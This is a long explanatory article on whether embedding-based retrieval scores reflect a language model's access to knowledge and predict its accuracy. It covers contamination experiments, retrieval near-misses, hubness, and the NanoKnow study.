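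The correlation between the retrieval score and difficulty was 0.034, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Kumaran and colleagues present the two as conceptually distinct, and the low correlation fits that view. It also suits the score's use as a control variable, because a variable that duplicated difficulty would add nothing to the regression.

But the study measures difficulty by GPT-4o's accuracy, so the same low correlation of 0.034 means that the score fails the test of convergent validity. The score accounts for about 0.1% of the variation in accuracy, and with 1,000 questions, a correlation this small could easily be due to chance.

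The design of the test may partly explain the score's poor results. Multiple choice makes accuracy an imperfect measure of knowledge, because a model that has never heard of the Rosenblatt Award can still rule out Golden Gate as an answer. GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right here, but *HalluLens* reports that it got less than 40% right on the original SimpleQA, where it had to produce the answers itself. The questions are also nearly all obscure, so exposure may vary too little between them for any score to detect. But accuracy varied a lot between questions, with a standard deviation of 0.32, so a good measure had plenty of variation to predict.

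The failed searches cannot explain the result by themselves either. If the 60% of the variance they account for were pure noise and the other 40% measured access to knowledge perfectly, correcting for the noise would raise the correlation only from 0.034 to about 0.05. The true correlation between access and accuracy could be as high as 0.3 only if access accounted for no more than about 1% of the score's variance.

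The score was more closely related to the questions' wording and topics. Its correlation with one of the ten embedding numbers was 0.20. That isn't surprising, since the same embedding model produced both, but it is awkward because the researchers meant the score to be separate from such features.

### How noise shrinks an effect

A noisy measure makes a real cause look weak. In a simple case, with random noise and no overlap between predictors, the standardized effects are related like this:

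observed effect = true effect × √(share of the measure's variance that is not noise)

The observed effect of the retrieval score on free abstention was about 0.10, ignoring the sign. This is how large the true effect of access to knowledge would have to be to produce it:

| Share of the score's variance that reflects access | True effect that would appear as 0.10 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.10 |
| 40% | 0.16 |
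| 10% | 0.32 |
| 1% | 1.02 |

The effect of confidence was 0.99. So if only 1% of the retrieval score's variance reflected access to knowledge, access could matter as much as confidence and still produce the published result. The formula is only approximate for logistic regression, and the observed effect might be due to chance, so these rows are not estimates of the true effect. They show that the study can rule out little while the score's noise level is unknown. The correlation with accuracy suggests that the score is very noisy.

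When predictors overlap, noise in measuring one also shifts some of its apparent effect to the others. Suppose people with wine cellars live longer only because they are rich. A researcher who controls for exact wealth will find that cellars make no difference, but one who estimates wealth from surnames will find that cellars still seem to prolong life, because owning one is a better sign of wealth than a surname is. Similarly, if access to knowledge makes a model confident, a regression with a good measure of confidence and a poor measure of access will attribute most of the effect to confidence. The finding that confidence had 9.7 times the effect of the retrieval score therefore depends on how well the researchers measured each, as well as on how much each matters.

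The multiple-choice format gave confidence a further advantage over the retrieval score. The researchers recorded Gemma's internal activity after it had read a question but before it reached the options, and this activity did not predict its confidence. Confidence evidently depended on the options, which the retrieval score does not include. The same activity did help to predict abstention, with an AUROC of 0.62 after the researchers had accounted for confidence, both as read from probabilities and as stated in words. When they also accounted for difficulty, the embedding numbers and the retrieval score, the AUROC fell only to 0.60. Something about the questions affected whether Gemma abstained, and these measures, including the retrieval score, did not account for most of it.

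None of this undermines the study's main claim, that confidence influences abstention, because the best evidence for it is an experiment that doesn't involve the retrieval score. While Gemma was answering, Kumaran and colleagues added to its internal activity either a pattern typical of high confidence or the reverse of that pattern. At the strongest settings, Gemma abstained on 7.0% of questions with the high-confidence pattern and 66.5% with the reverse. The experiment doesn't explain why a model is more confident about some questions than others. An obvious possible reason is that it can access the relevant facts more easily.

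## Are answers more accurate when questions resemble the training text?

Kumaran and colleagues' retrieval score had almost no correlation with GPT-4o's accuracy, but it was based on the openings of a few Wikipedia articles. Open models allow a fairer test because researchers can search their training text. Some of these tests found no relationship between similarity and accuracy, and others found a very strong one.

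Studies reach different answers mainly because they compare different things. With a model trained on the Pile, researchers could check whether it does better on benchmarks that resemble the Pile than on benchmarks that don't. They could also check whether, within a single benchmark, it does better on the questions closest to the Pile. Or they could train the model twice, with and without a certain passage, and ask both versions the same questions. Training on the passage might make a question that resembles it much easier, even if questions that resemble the training text are no easier overall than the rest.

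The strongest results come from comparisons between models, but someone using a retrieval score to decide which answers to trust is comparing questions put to one model.

### Comparing benchmarks

Many researchers assume that a model performs better on a task when the task's text is similar to the model's training text. Yauney, Reif and Mimno (2023), in *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance*, called this the similarity hypothesis and tested it on three models. Pythia-6.9B was trained on the Pile, and T5 v1.1 XL on C4. Flan-T5 XL is a version of T5 with extra training on more than 1,800 tasks.

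The researchers first kept the task the same and changed the language. Pythia classified posts as coming from an online forum about either bicycles or theoretical computer science. The posts were in English, like most of the Pile, and the researchers used Google Translate to translate them into six other languages, from French to Swahili. Pythia did best in English, and when only part of each post was translated, its score tended to fall as the translated share rose. Large differences in similarity therefore matched differences in performance, but the measure was too coarse to rank the six translations.

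The next experiment used the same posts but had Pythia classify them as posted before or after noon. The text was about as similar to the Pile as before, but accuracy fell to chance.

They then turned to 16 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-bench Lite, which range from logic puzzles to Hindu mythology, and measured each task's similarity to the training text in six ways. Two of the measures use cosine similarity with every document in the Pile or C4. MAUVE compares the distributions of two collections of text in the embedding space, and KL divergence compares how often pairs of words occur in them. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, and some researchers treat it as a sign of how unfamiliar the text is. These are the rank correlations with accuracy when the prompt contained no worked examples:

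| Measure | Sign if the hypothesis holds | Pythia | T5 | Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest cosine similarity | + | 0.08 | −0.10 | 0.14 |
| Mean cosine similarity of the 1,000 closest documents | + | 0.07 | −0.05 | 0.19 |
| MAUVE | + | −0.36 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| KL divergence | − | −0.06 | −0.10 | −0.67 |
| Perplexity of the question | − | 0.09 | −0.13 | −0.16 |
| Perplexity of the correct answer | − | 0.44 | 0.09 | −0.21 |

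The researchers also tested T5 and Flan-T5 with two worked examples, which brought the number of correlations to 30. Because there were so many, they required a P value below 0.0017, and none met it. With only 16 tasks, a correlation had to reach about 0.72 to pass, so the test could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Flan-T5's correlation of −0.67 for KL divergence came close. Correlations for the highest cosine similarity, the usual retrieval score, never came close and had the wrong sign in three of the five runs.

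The measures did not agree with one another either. MAUVE and cosine similarity should both rise with similarity, but tasks with higher cosine similarity tended to have lower MAUVE scores. The correlations were −0.48 for C4 and −0.38 for the Pile, neither statistically significant. Only the two versions of cosine similarity were clearly correlated, at 0.95.

More positively, *Quantifying the Importance of Data Alignment in Downstream Model Performance* (2025) reports that similarity between training and test datasets accounted for 80% of the variation in how well models predicted the words of the test data. This is different from answer accuracy, because a model can predict a text well and still fail at questions about it. For example, Pythia could predict the words of a bicycle post equally well whether it then had to name the forum or guess the time of day.

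### Comparing questions within one benchmark

Because some benchmarks are harder than others, Yauney and colleagues also compared questions within each task. For up to 100 questions per task, they computed each question's highest cosine similarity to any document in the training corpus, which took more than a minute per question. The questions that Pythia answered correctly were no closer to the Pile than the ones it got wrong. The same was true for T5 with C4, and for a version of T5 tuned on GLUE, a collection of language tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive.

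Unlike the GPT-4o study, this one searched all of the real training text, so gaps in the corpus can't explain the result. A lack of variation in similarity might explain it, because the values in the published charts lie between 0.85 and 1. Most of the tasks also test reasoning or language, and few questions depend on a stored fact, so the result is weaker evidence about quiz questions. Other researchers have found that accuracy on quiz questions rises with the number of relevant documents.

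Similarity scores can also serve the opposite purpose, which is to pick out questions that a model could not have memorized. Hartill, Bensemann and colleagues (2023), in *Do Smaller Language Models Answer Contextualised Questions Through Memorisation Or Generalisation?*, compared test questions with the questions they had used to tune BART, a small language model. Their score includes the answers:

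score = 100 × [cos(test question, training question) + cos(test answer, training answer)] / 2

"What is a tool for indicating air pressure?" and "Which weather instrument measures air pressure?" both have the answer "barometer", and the pair scores 95 for similarity. Hartill and colleagues read the most similar pairs at various cut-offs and settled on 60, below which they found no pair that would let BART answer from memory. They also dropped any question whose answer shared a word with the answer to the closest training question. These two filters left 652 of 3,277 questions in DROP, a test of reading and arithmetic. Adding synthetic number exercises to BART's training raised its score on those 652 from 41.7 to 45.5, and its score on 197 questions from ROPES, another reading test, from 41.9 to 52.6. The researchers concluded that memory could not explain these gains.

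To reach their conclusion, the researchers assume that the embedding model detects every similarity that could help BART, and that the pairs they read were typical of the rest. They also searched only the tuning questions, not BART's pretraining text, which may have contained some of the answers. This barely affects their comparison, since both versions of BART had the same pretraining, but the answer to a question they call "unmemorisable" could still have been in that text.

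Their figures also show how BART did on dissimilar questions before it had the number exercises:

| Test | All questions | Questions scoring below 60 |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 55.6 | 61.5 |
| ROPES | 41.2 | 46.5 |
| DROP-CS | 32.0 | 36.3 |
| DROP | 40.2 | 41.0 |
| PIQA | 63.5 | 62.2 |
| QASC | 37.7 | 35.7 |
| NewsQA | 57.3 | 52.8 |

BART did better than average on the least similar questions in four tests and worse in three. This fits the 2023 result from Pythia and T5, but it doesn't prove that similarity has no effect, because the groups of questions may differ in other ways.

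Even when similarity does go with accuracy, the topic of the questions may be responsible. In this invented example, a model answers 100 questions about football and 100 about medieval law:

| Topic (invented numbers) | Right answers, high similarity | Right answers, low similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Football | 64 of 80 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Medieval law | 6 of 20 (30%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| Both | 70 of 100 (70%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |

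Overall, the model is much more accurate on questions that closely resemble the training text, but within each topic similarity makes no difference. The overall gap arises because the model is more accurate on football than on law, and most football questions have a close match in the training text while most law questions don't. The similarity score therefore wouldn't help a lawyer who asks only about medieval law judge which answers to trust. Over all 200 questions, the score predicts correct answers with an AUROC of 0.65, while the topic alone would give 0.75.

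*Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) found 24% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, word for word in OLMo 2's training text. OLMo 2 7B was 6.2 points more accurate on those questions than on the others. Models from other developers had gaps on the same questions too, 6.4 points for EuroLLM-9B and 8.4 for Llama 3.1 8B. Either the matched questions are easier, or all three models benefited from exposure because the same web pages were in their training data.

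Other models can serve as a baseline for such gaps. In HellaSwag, models pick the right continuation of a text, and many of the texts come from the how-to site WikiHow. OLMo 2 1B scored 4.3 points higher on the WikiHow items that appear with their correct continuation in its training data than on WikiHow items in general. For the seven other models that Godey and colleagues tested, the average gap on the same items was 1.6 points. OLMo's exposure to the items in training might explain the remaining difference of about 2.7 points.

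### Measuring density instead of the closest match

Kirchenbauer, Honke and colleagues (2024), in *LMD3*, used a kernel density estimate, which takes account of all the training text around a question:

density(q) = [K(x1, q) + K(x2, q) + ... + K(xn, q)] / n

Here q is the question's embedding and x1 to xn are the embeddings of the n training passages. The kernel K gives each passage its weight, so the density is the average weight of all the passages. The researchers mostly used the Gaussian kernel:

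K(x, q) = exp(−distance² / (2h²))

The bandwidth h sets how quickly the weight shrinks with distance. For embeddings of length 1, the squared distance is 2 × (1 − cosine similarity), which gives these weights for the two bandwidths that the researchers relied on most:

| Cosine similarity | Weight at h = 0.1 | Weight at h = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (exact copy) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.92 |
| 0.9 | 0.00005 | 0.67 |
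| 0.5 | practically 0 | 0.14 |

At 0.1 the density is close to a count of exact copies, while at 0.5 it reflects how much text covers the same broad subject.

To try this on a real corpus, the researchers cut the Pile into 3.5 billion overlapping segments of 50 words. For each query, they found the 1,000 nearest segments and randomly sampled 10,000 others. They analyzed the two groups separately because the nearest 1,000 make up less than a millionth of the total in the full formula.

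The results depended on the type of text. Random segments of the Pile with more nearby text had lower perplexity in Pythia 6.9B. For MMLU, nearby density had no reliable relationship with the perplexity of the questions (P = 0.95) and a small one with the perplexity of the correct answers. For questions from the OpenOrca collection, density was related to the perplexity of the questions but not the answers. When density was based on the random segments, text from the Pile tended to have slightly higher perplexity where density was higher, the opposite of what was expected.

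The regression coefficient for MMLU answers was −53.9, which is the predicted change in perplexity if density rose from 0 to 1. A density of 1 would require all 1,000 nearest segments to be exact copies of the question. A more realistic increase of 0.01 would go with a drop in perplexity of about half a point. Kirchenbauer and colleagues call the effect of nearby density small. They measured only perplexity in this part of the study, so their results don't show whether models answer questions in dense regions more accurately.

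### Adding paraphrases to the training data

Kirchenbauer and colleagues got much clearer results by changing the training data. They had GPT-4 Turbo write three paraphrases of each of 1,000 MMLU questions, including the answer options. Then they tuned several copies of Llama 2 7B on about 100,000 other questions plus zero to three paraphrases of each MMLU question, with or without one exact copy. They tested every version of the model on the same questions, so differences in difficulty could not distort the comparison.

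One exact copy multiplied the odds of a right answer by 1.87, enough to raise a 50% chance to 65%. Assuming the usual coding for ordered categories, the published coefficients imply that three paraphrases multiplied the odds by about 1.8. Density at h = 0.1 also predicted accuracy (P < 0.001), probably because exact copies raise it. Its coefficient implies that one copy multiplies the odds by about 1.75, close to the measured 1.87. A paraphrase with a cosine similarity of 0.9 would barely change this density, although the paraphrases clearly helped the model.

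The researchers also tried removing whole subject areas from the tuning questions. The densities fell as expected, but the changes in accuracy were small and inconsistent. Oddly, leaving out mathematics seemed to affect biology more than the other subjects.

To find out whether a paraphrase helps more than text that is merely similar, Spiesberger and colleagues tuned Olmo 3 7B on rewritten versions of half the questions in a benchmark. For comparison, they tuned it on the training items that had the highest cosine similarity to the benchmark without being equivalent to any of its questions. These are the percentages of right answers:

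| Added training data | MuSR (reasoning about stories) | MBPP (short Python programs) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0 | 46.4 |
| Exact copies | 87.9 | 63.0 |
| Rewritten versions | 85.7 to 87.5 | 55.1 |
| Similar items, not equivalent | 65.3 and 68.6 | 48.8 |

The rows for copies and rewritten versions cover the half of the questions that the model trained on in some form. Similar items changed accuracy by less than 3 points, which is within the margin of error. This is unsurprising for MuSR, since even the closest training items had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4. MBPP is the better test because its similar items were much closer. The copies and rewritten versions came with worked solutions by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, which may account for part of their advantage.

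Remembered answers can't explain all of the gain. Accuracy rose just as much, to between 86% and 88%, on the other half of MuSR, which the model had not trained on in any form. The model evidently learned how to handle that type of problem. Paraphrases also don't always help. On the logic puzzles of ZebraLogic, they raised accuracy only from 36.9% to 39.2%, and versions with more changes lowered it to 28.0%.

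Spiesberger and colleagues then tested a more realistic proportion of rewritten questions, replacing 500 of 10,000 ordinary tuning examples with rewritten MuSR questions, four for each of 125 originals. After ten passes over the data, Olmo 3 was 16.9 points more accurate on the 125 originals than a version tuned without the rewritten questions. The gains were 13.2 points for Qwen3 8B and 15.3 for Qwen3.5 9B. *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025) found that training on paraphrased questions also inflates the scores of models that take both images and text.

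All of these experiments concern tuning, which uses far less text than pretraining. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) pretrained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens, into which they had inserted benchmark questions and their answers. The model had an advantage of about 1 point on questions that occurred four times and 19 points on questions that occurred 144 times. The highest cosine similarity between a question and the training text would be about the same in both cases.

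The effect of training on test questions also depends on the rest of the model's training. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports that copies of a mathematics test in the training text raise scores more in larger models, and that adding fresh text reduces the effect. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026), a small Qwen model did better on school mathematics right after training on the test questions. After further pretraining, it was no more accurate than a version that had never trained on them, although a search of its training text would have found them all. Tuning on similar problems later brought the advantage back.

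### Matching the whole corpus to the benchmark

Yauney and colleagues suggested testing whether similarity causes accuracy by pretraining models on text chosen for its similarity to particular tasks. Other researchers have since done this in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, a 2025 paper based on more than 500 models. They ranked web documents by the similarity of their embeddings to those of a benchmark's practice questions, after removing documents that overlapped with the actual test. Models trained on the top-ranked text needed less than half as much computation to match the accuracy of models trained on a strong existing dataset. Even the top-ranked documents had cosine similarities of only about 0.5, so a large amount of moderately similar text can help when no single passage is close.

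Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, got similar results without embeddings. They compared how often each word occurs in the corpus and in the benchmark, using the cross-entropy:

cross-entropy = −(sum over words w of Q(w) × log P(w))

Q(w) is the word's share of the benchmark and P(w) is its share of the corpus. The cross-entropy is low if the benchmark's common words are also common in the corpus. On all ten benchmarks, models trained on corpora with lower cross-entropy were more accurate. Since corpora also differ in quality, the researchers then kept between 20% and 100% of the documents in a single corpus, DCLM, and trained each model on 70 billion tokens. Average accuracy on the seven tests they had targeted rose by about 14 percentage points for each one-bit drop in cross-entropy, with a correlation of −0.997 over the five levels of selection.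 Accuracy on four tests they had not targeted showed no such trend.

This is nearly the same measure that failed in the 2023 comparison of benchmarks. For a given benchmark, cross-entropy is KL divergence plus a constant, although the 2023 study counted pairs of words instead of single words. The correlation was almost perfect across different corpora with the same tests, but it was −0.06 for Pythia and −0.10 for T5 across different tests with the same corpus. Tests also differ in difficulty, which can easily outweigh the effect of similarity.

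Some of that difficulty comes from the text itself. In *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026) calculate that a model needs about ten times as much capacity to store a context that ten words could follow equally well as it needs to store one that only one word could follow.

The 2023 findings have therefore held up for comparisons between benchmarks, while the newer experiments show that similar training text can make a model more accurate. But these experiments do not repeat the 2023 comparison of individual questions, which covered only models of up to about 7 billion parameters, small by current standards. A retrieval score involves the same kind of comparison, because the training text stays fixed while the questions vary in difficulty.

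## Does a similar passage contain the answer?

The passage most similar to a question may not state the answer. *Sufficient Context* (2024) defines a passage as sufficient if it has enough information to support a plausible, definite answer, even if that answer is wrong because the passage is mistaken. Cosine similarity compares overall meaning, so an insufficient passage can score higher than a sufficient one.

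### The right subject and the wrong answer

Dates cause many near misses. Hassani, Romero and colleagues (2026), in *TEMPS*, give the question "Who was the Director-General of the World Health Organization between 2006 and 2017?" A passage about someone who held the post in other years is as close in subject as one containing the answer, but it names the wrong person. *EviNote-RAG* (2025) describes a system that was asked for the Best Picture winner for 1976. It found pages about the ceremony held in 1976, which honored the films of 1975, and answered from those. The intended answer was *Rocky*, a 1976 film that won at the 1977 ceremony.

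Cosine similarity is also symmetric, so it doesn't capture whether one text covers the other. A statement about the whole of 2020 may answer a question about one day that year, but a statement about one day may not answer a question about the whole year.

On a benchmark with many passages that match a question's subject but not its time period, the top result from an OpenAI embedding model was correct for only 29.9% of questions. Three other models scored between 9.5% and 38.5%. But some embedding models handle dates much better. E5 had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.79 on the same benchmark. This score would be 1 if a correct passage always came first and 0.5 if it always came second. Adding a module that Hassani and colleagues built to compare dates raised the score only to 0.80.

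The wording of dates also affects whether the top passage contains the answer. *MRAG* (2024) reports that it did for 85.8% of one set of questions. The figure fell to 54.7% after the researchers reworded the time constraints so that the dates in questions and passages no longer matched. A passage can also include the words of the answer without supporting it. The top passage contained evidence for the answer for only 45.0% of questions before the change and 20.3% after it.

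Shared names lead to similar errors. *Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP* (Chen, Gudipati and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "What musical instrument does Abe Lincoln play?", which is about a trombonist. One system ranked the president's Wikipedia page first and the trombonist's sixth. The paper also tested DPR, a search program that uses embeddings, on thousands of questions about people who share a name. DPR ranked the right page first for 19.6% of questions about the most popular person with each name and 7.9% of questions about the others. A retrieval score could therefore be high for an obscure person because the corpus contains a lot of text about a famous namesake.

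Negating a sentence can reverse its meaning but barely change its embedding. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase and with its negation. Eight of nine embedding models gave the negation a higher similarity score than the paraphrase, and the ninth gave both the same score. With gte-base-en-v1.5, for example, the cosine similarity was 0.82 for the paraphrase and 0.94 for the negation. This headline was an especially bad case. Across a larger set of sentence pairs that people had rated as nearly equivalent, the paraphrase was closer than the negation about 77% of the time.

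If someone asks whether polar bear DNA might help fight obesity, the headline and its negation give opposite answers. Other negations don't answer the question they resemble. "Oasis did not play their first gig in London" is similar to "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" but doesn't name the venue, the Boardwalk.

### Answers that score low

In the earlier invented example, the newspaper report that named the medal's winner scored lower than an encyclopedia entry that didn't. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect in controlled tests in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*. They turned facts from Wikipedia articles into questions and edited the articles into pairs that differed in only one respect.

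They first tested whether the presence of the answer affects a passage's score. For the question "What is the sister city of Leonessa?", one version of the passage begins with the fact that Leonessa is twinned with the French town of Gonesse, and the other begins with where in Italy Leonessa is. Most of the embedding models gave higher scores on average to versions with the answer. The original Contriever, which was trained without labeled questions, gave higher scores on average to versions without it.

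Other changes to a document often affected its similarity score more than whether it contained the answer. Scores fell when the sentence with the answer came later in the document or had more text around it, and rose when the document repeated the name in the question. For "When was Seyhun born?", a passage that gives the architect's dates also scored lower if it called him "Houshang Seyhoun" than if it used the question's spelling.

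The researchers then combined these effects in pairs of documents. For a question about the publisher of the video game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, one document repeated the title and added that the game received mixed reviews. The other stated that Ubisoft published it, but in the middle of sentences about a town in Nigeria. Across 250 such pairs, eight search models ranked the document with the answer higher between 0.4% and 8.0% of the time.

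Few real documents are this awkward, so the percentages don't estimate how often ordinary searches fail. Fayyaz and colleagues also used dot products, which depend on the lengths of the embeddings as well as the angle between them, so the effects could be larger or smaller with cosine similarity. The likely cause is that a whole passage gets only one embedding, which is true with either measure. *Your Embedding Model is SMARTer Than You Think* (2026) warns that a high score can then reflect general relatedness rather than the one detail that matters.

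### What a cosine depends on

Similarity scores also depend on how developers trained the embedding model. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, proved this for simple linear models of the kind used to recommend films. Such a model gives each viewer and film an embedding, and predicts the viewer's interest in the film from the dot product of their embeddings.

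Suppose two films have the embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1), and a viewer has (2, 1). The dot products are 3 and 1, so the model recommends the first film. If we triple the first number in each film's embedding and divide the viewer's first number by 3, the films become (3, 1) and (3, −1), and the viewer becomes (2/3, 1). The dot products and predictions stay the same, but the cosine similarity between the films rises from 0 to 0.8. If we instead tripled the films' second numbers and divided the viewer's by 3, the similarity would fall to −0.8.

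One common training method doesn't favor any of these versions over the others. Steck and colleagues showed that a model could even give every pair of different films a cosine similarity of 0 without changing its predictions. Another common method produces unique cosines, but the researchers couldn't say whether those are the best measure of similarity.

They expect similar or worse problems in deep networks but did not prove it. One remedy they suggest is training on cosine similarity directly. Text-embedding models often come close to this because they scale every embedding to length 1, which makes the dot product equal to the cosine. The strongest part of the argument therefore doesn't apply to these models, though their cosines still depend on the training examples and settings.

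### Is there enough room in an embedding?

Another possible weakness is size. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how many numbers an embedding needs if some query must be able to retrieve every possible set of k documents from a corpus of n. They required each document in the set to score at least 2γ higher than every document outside it, and proved that

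d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

Here d is the number of dimensions in the embedding and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents from n. Each set of k documents needs its own query embedding, and the required gap in scores keeps these embeddings at least a certain distance apart, so only a limited number fit in d dimensions.

For a million documents and a gap of 0.2, retrieving any pair takes at least 12 numbers, any set of 100 takes at least 425, and any set of 1,000 takes at least 3,296. Most large search systems use fewer than 1,000 numbers. But a retrieval score usually needs only the closest passage, so k is 1, and the formula gives a minimum of 8 for the 97 million documents of FineWeb-Edu. Real models need more than the minimum, but they have hundreds of numbers available, so this limit is unlikely to cause errors in a retrieval score.

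Weller and colleagues also created LIMIT, a test with 50,000 short profiles of people and the things they like. Each query asks who likes a certain thing, and exactly two profiles are correct. Leading embedding models struggled to get even 20% of the correct profiles into their top 100 results, while BM25 was nearly perfect. BM25 had an advantage because the queries and profiles used the same words. When the researchers replaced the words in a smaller version of the test with synonyms, BM25's score fell by more than 89%, while one embedding model's score fell by 38.9%.

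Embeddings of only 12 numbers can fit the smaller version of LIMIT, so embedding size doesn't explain these failures. Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in 20 datasets in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*. They kept the document embeddings fixed and used the known right documents to calculate the best possible embedding for each query. In nearly every dataset, these ideal embeddings retrieved at least 95% of the right documents. The query embeddings that models computed rarely retrieved more than half, and often retrieved less than a quarter.

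Training improved retrieval mainly for the queries used in training. On BRIGHT, a set of questions that take some reasoning to match to documents, one embedding model retrieved 98.2% of the right documents for its training queries and 24.5% for new ones. So a suitable passage can be in the corpus and have a usable embedding but still get a low score because the question's embedding is in the wrong place.

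Some search programs keep a separate embedding for each word or piece of a word instead of one for the whole passage. Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) proved in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* that for some ranking tasks, single embeddings would have to be exponentially large, while sets of embeddings could stay fairly small. After training, a program of this type retrieved 99.8% of the right profiles for new LIMIT queries. But a program that matches words more precisely may still fail to recognize an answer. ColBERT, an earlier program of the same type, chose the document with the answer in only 7.6% of the pairs that Fayyaz and colleagues designed to mislead.

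### Passages that are near to everything

In spaces with many dimensions, some points become "hubs", which are among the nearest neighbors of very many other points, while many points are among the nearest neighbors of almost none. Nielsen and Hansen (2023), in *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces*, found this in several popular embedding models, including all-MiniLM-L12-v2, a larger relative of the model that Kumaran and colleagues used for their retrieval score.

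The researchers listed the ten nearest neighbors of every text in a collection of newsgroup posts. On average, a text appears on ten lists. The collection included 268 texts that were empty or contained only spaces, and with one embedding model, ten of these each appeared on more than 100 lists. If one of them were the closest match to a question, the retrieval score would measure the question's similarity to a blank text.

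Removing blank passages is easy, but hubs can also contain ordinary text. With all-MiniLM-L12-v2, two corrections that distributed texts more evenly across the neighbor lists reduced the error rate of a program that sorted posts by topic from 32.4% to 30.0%. Hubs were much less of a problem in news articles and Yahoo Answers questions, where the corrections made almost no difference. The study compared texts with one another rather than questions with passages, so it doesn't show how often a hub would determine a retrieval score.

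### Why one threshold does not suit every question

In the invented example, a similarity cutoff such as 0.7 can't separate the passages that contain the answer from those that don't. The encyclopedia entry that names no medal winner scores higher than all three passages that name the river, so any cutoff high enough to exclude the entry would also exclude those three.

Some differences in similarity scores come from the words in the question. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) found that cosine similarity underestimates how similar frequent words are, compared with human judgments. The study looked at individual words in the language model BERT. If the effect carries over to whole passages, a question in everyday words could get a lower score than one full of rare names, even when the training text has equally good passages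 for both.

The score also depends on how much text the corpus has on a subject. Adding passages can never lower the maximum score, so a subject with 10,000 pages has many more chances of a high score than one with ten, even if none of the extra pages contains the answer. Passage length, the number of times a name is repeated, and exact matches in dates and spelling also affect the score.

Embedding models score similarity on different scales, which researchers can correct for once per model. Differences between questions are harder to correct because they depend on which passages are in the corpus. To set a reliable similarity cutoff for each type of question, researchers would need examples where they had already checked whether the closest passages contained the answer.

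### NanoKnow: searching for the answer itself

Gu, Jedidi and Lin, of the University of Waterloo, made such checks for thousands of questions in *NanoKnow*. They used 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, which consists of real Google searches, and 10,570 from SQuAD, where the answers are phrases from Wikipedia passages. They searched FineWeb-Edu, the text behind the older nanochat models, in three steps:

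1. BM25 ranks the corpus's 97,230,848 documents for the question, and the program keeps the top 100.
2. The program looks for the correct answer in each of these documents, ignoring capital letters and extra spaces.
3. Where it finds the answer, it gives the language model Qwen3-8B the question and up to 256 words on either side of the match. Qwen3-8B judges whether the text answers the question.

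If at least one document passes the last step, the question is "supported". All other questions are "unsupported".

The third step removes passages that contain the expected answer only by coincidence. For a question about who won the previous year's women's college basketball championship, the expected answer is South Carolina, but the search found those words in an article about another team, which had lost a game to South Carolina. For a question about the subject of Justin Bieber's song "Love Yourself", the expected answer is Rihanna, but the matching document only mentioned that Icelandic artists had worked with her.

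| | Natural Questions | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Answer's words found in the top 100 documents | 73.9% | 78.9% |
| Also accepted by the judge (supported) | 66.2% | 70.9% |

About one in ten questions that passed the word match failed the judge's check. In total, the procedure found no document with the answer for a third of Natural Questions, although the search had returned documents that shared words with the question. An embedding search would also have given all of these questions a retrieval score.

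Even when a question is supported, most of the top-ranked documents may not answer it. The researchers counted the documents that passed all three steps and called an answer rare if there were 1 to 5, low-frequency if there were 6 to 20, medium if there were 21 to 50, and high if there were more. Most supported questions were in the first two groups, where at least 80 of the 100 documents for each question failed the check. Some of those documents may have given the answer in other words, and BM25 is not an embedding search, but the figures are some evidence that a document on the right subject usually doesn't answer the question.

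### Accuracy with and without support

The researchers tested eight nanochat models of three sizes. These are the percentages of supported questions for which the correct answer appeared word for word in the model's output, with the range across models of each size:

| Parameters | Natural Questions, no passage | Natural Questions, with FineWeb-Edu passage | SQuAD, no passage | SQuAD, with FineWeb-Edu passage | SQuAD, with original passage |
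|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 561 million | 0.3–0.4 | 2.1–2.8 | 0.3–0.5 | 1.6–2.2 | 4.2–8.6 |
| 1.9 billion | 19.6–19.8 | 46.8–51.6 | 11.4–12.2 | 46.5–48.3 | 67.2–68.6 |
| 2.2 billion | 23.9–25.0 | 47.9–50.3 | 14.1–16.7 | 47.6–51.2 | 67.0–72.1 |

When another language model marked the answers and accepted different wordings, the best closed-book scores were somewhat higher, at 28.3% on Natural Questions and 22.8% on SQuAD.

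In the researchers' published closed-book results, the official 1.9-billion-parameter model correctly answered 0.8% of unsupported questions on Natural Questions and 1.5% on SQuAD, compared with 19.6% and 11.4% of supported questions. The label is therefore much better at identifying questions the model can't answer than ones it can. Used as a score, with ties counting as half, the label would separate this model's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.68 on Natural Questions and 0.63 on SQuAD. These values are limited because the model still misses most supported questions.

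Exposure may not have caused the whole gap in accuracy, because the two groups contain different questions and some unsupported ones are hard for other reasons. For instance, the answer to the basketball question depends on the year someone asks it. The exact word match probably also favors short answers, because a long phrase is less likely to appear verbatim elsewhere. Long answers are also harder for a model to reproduce word for word.

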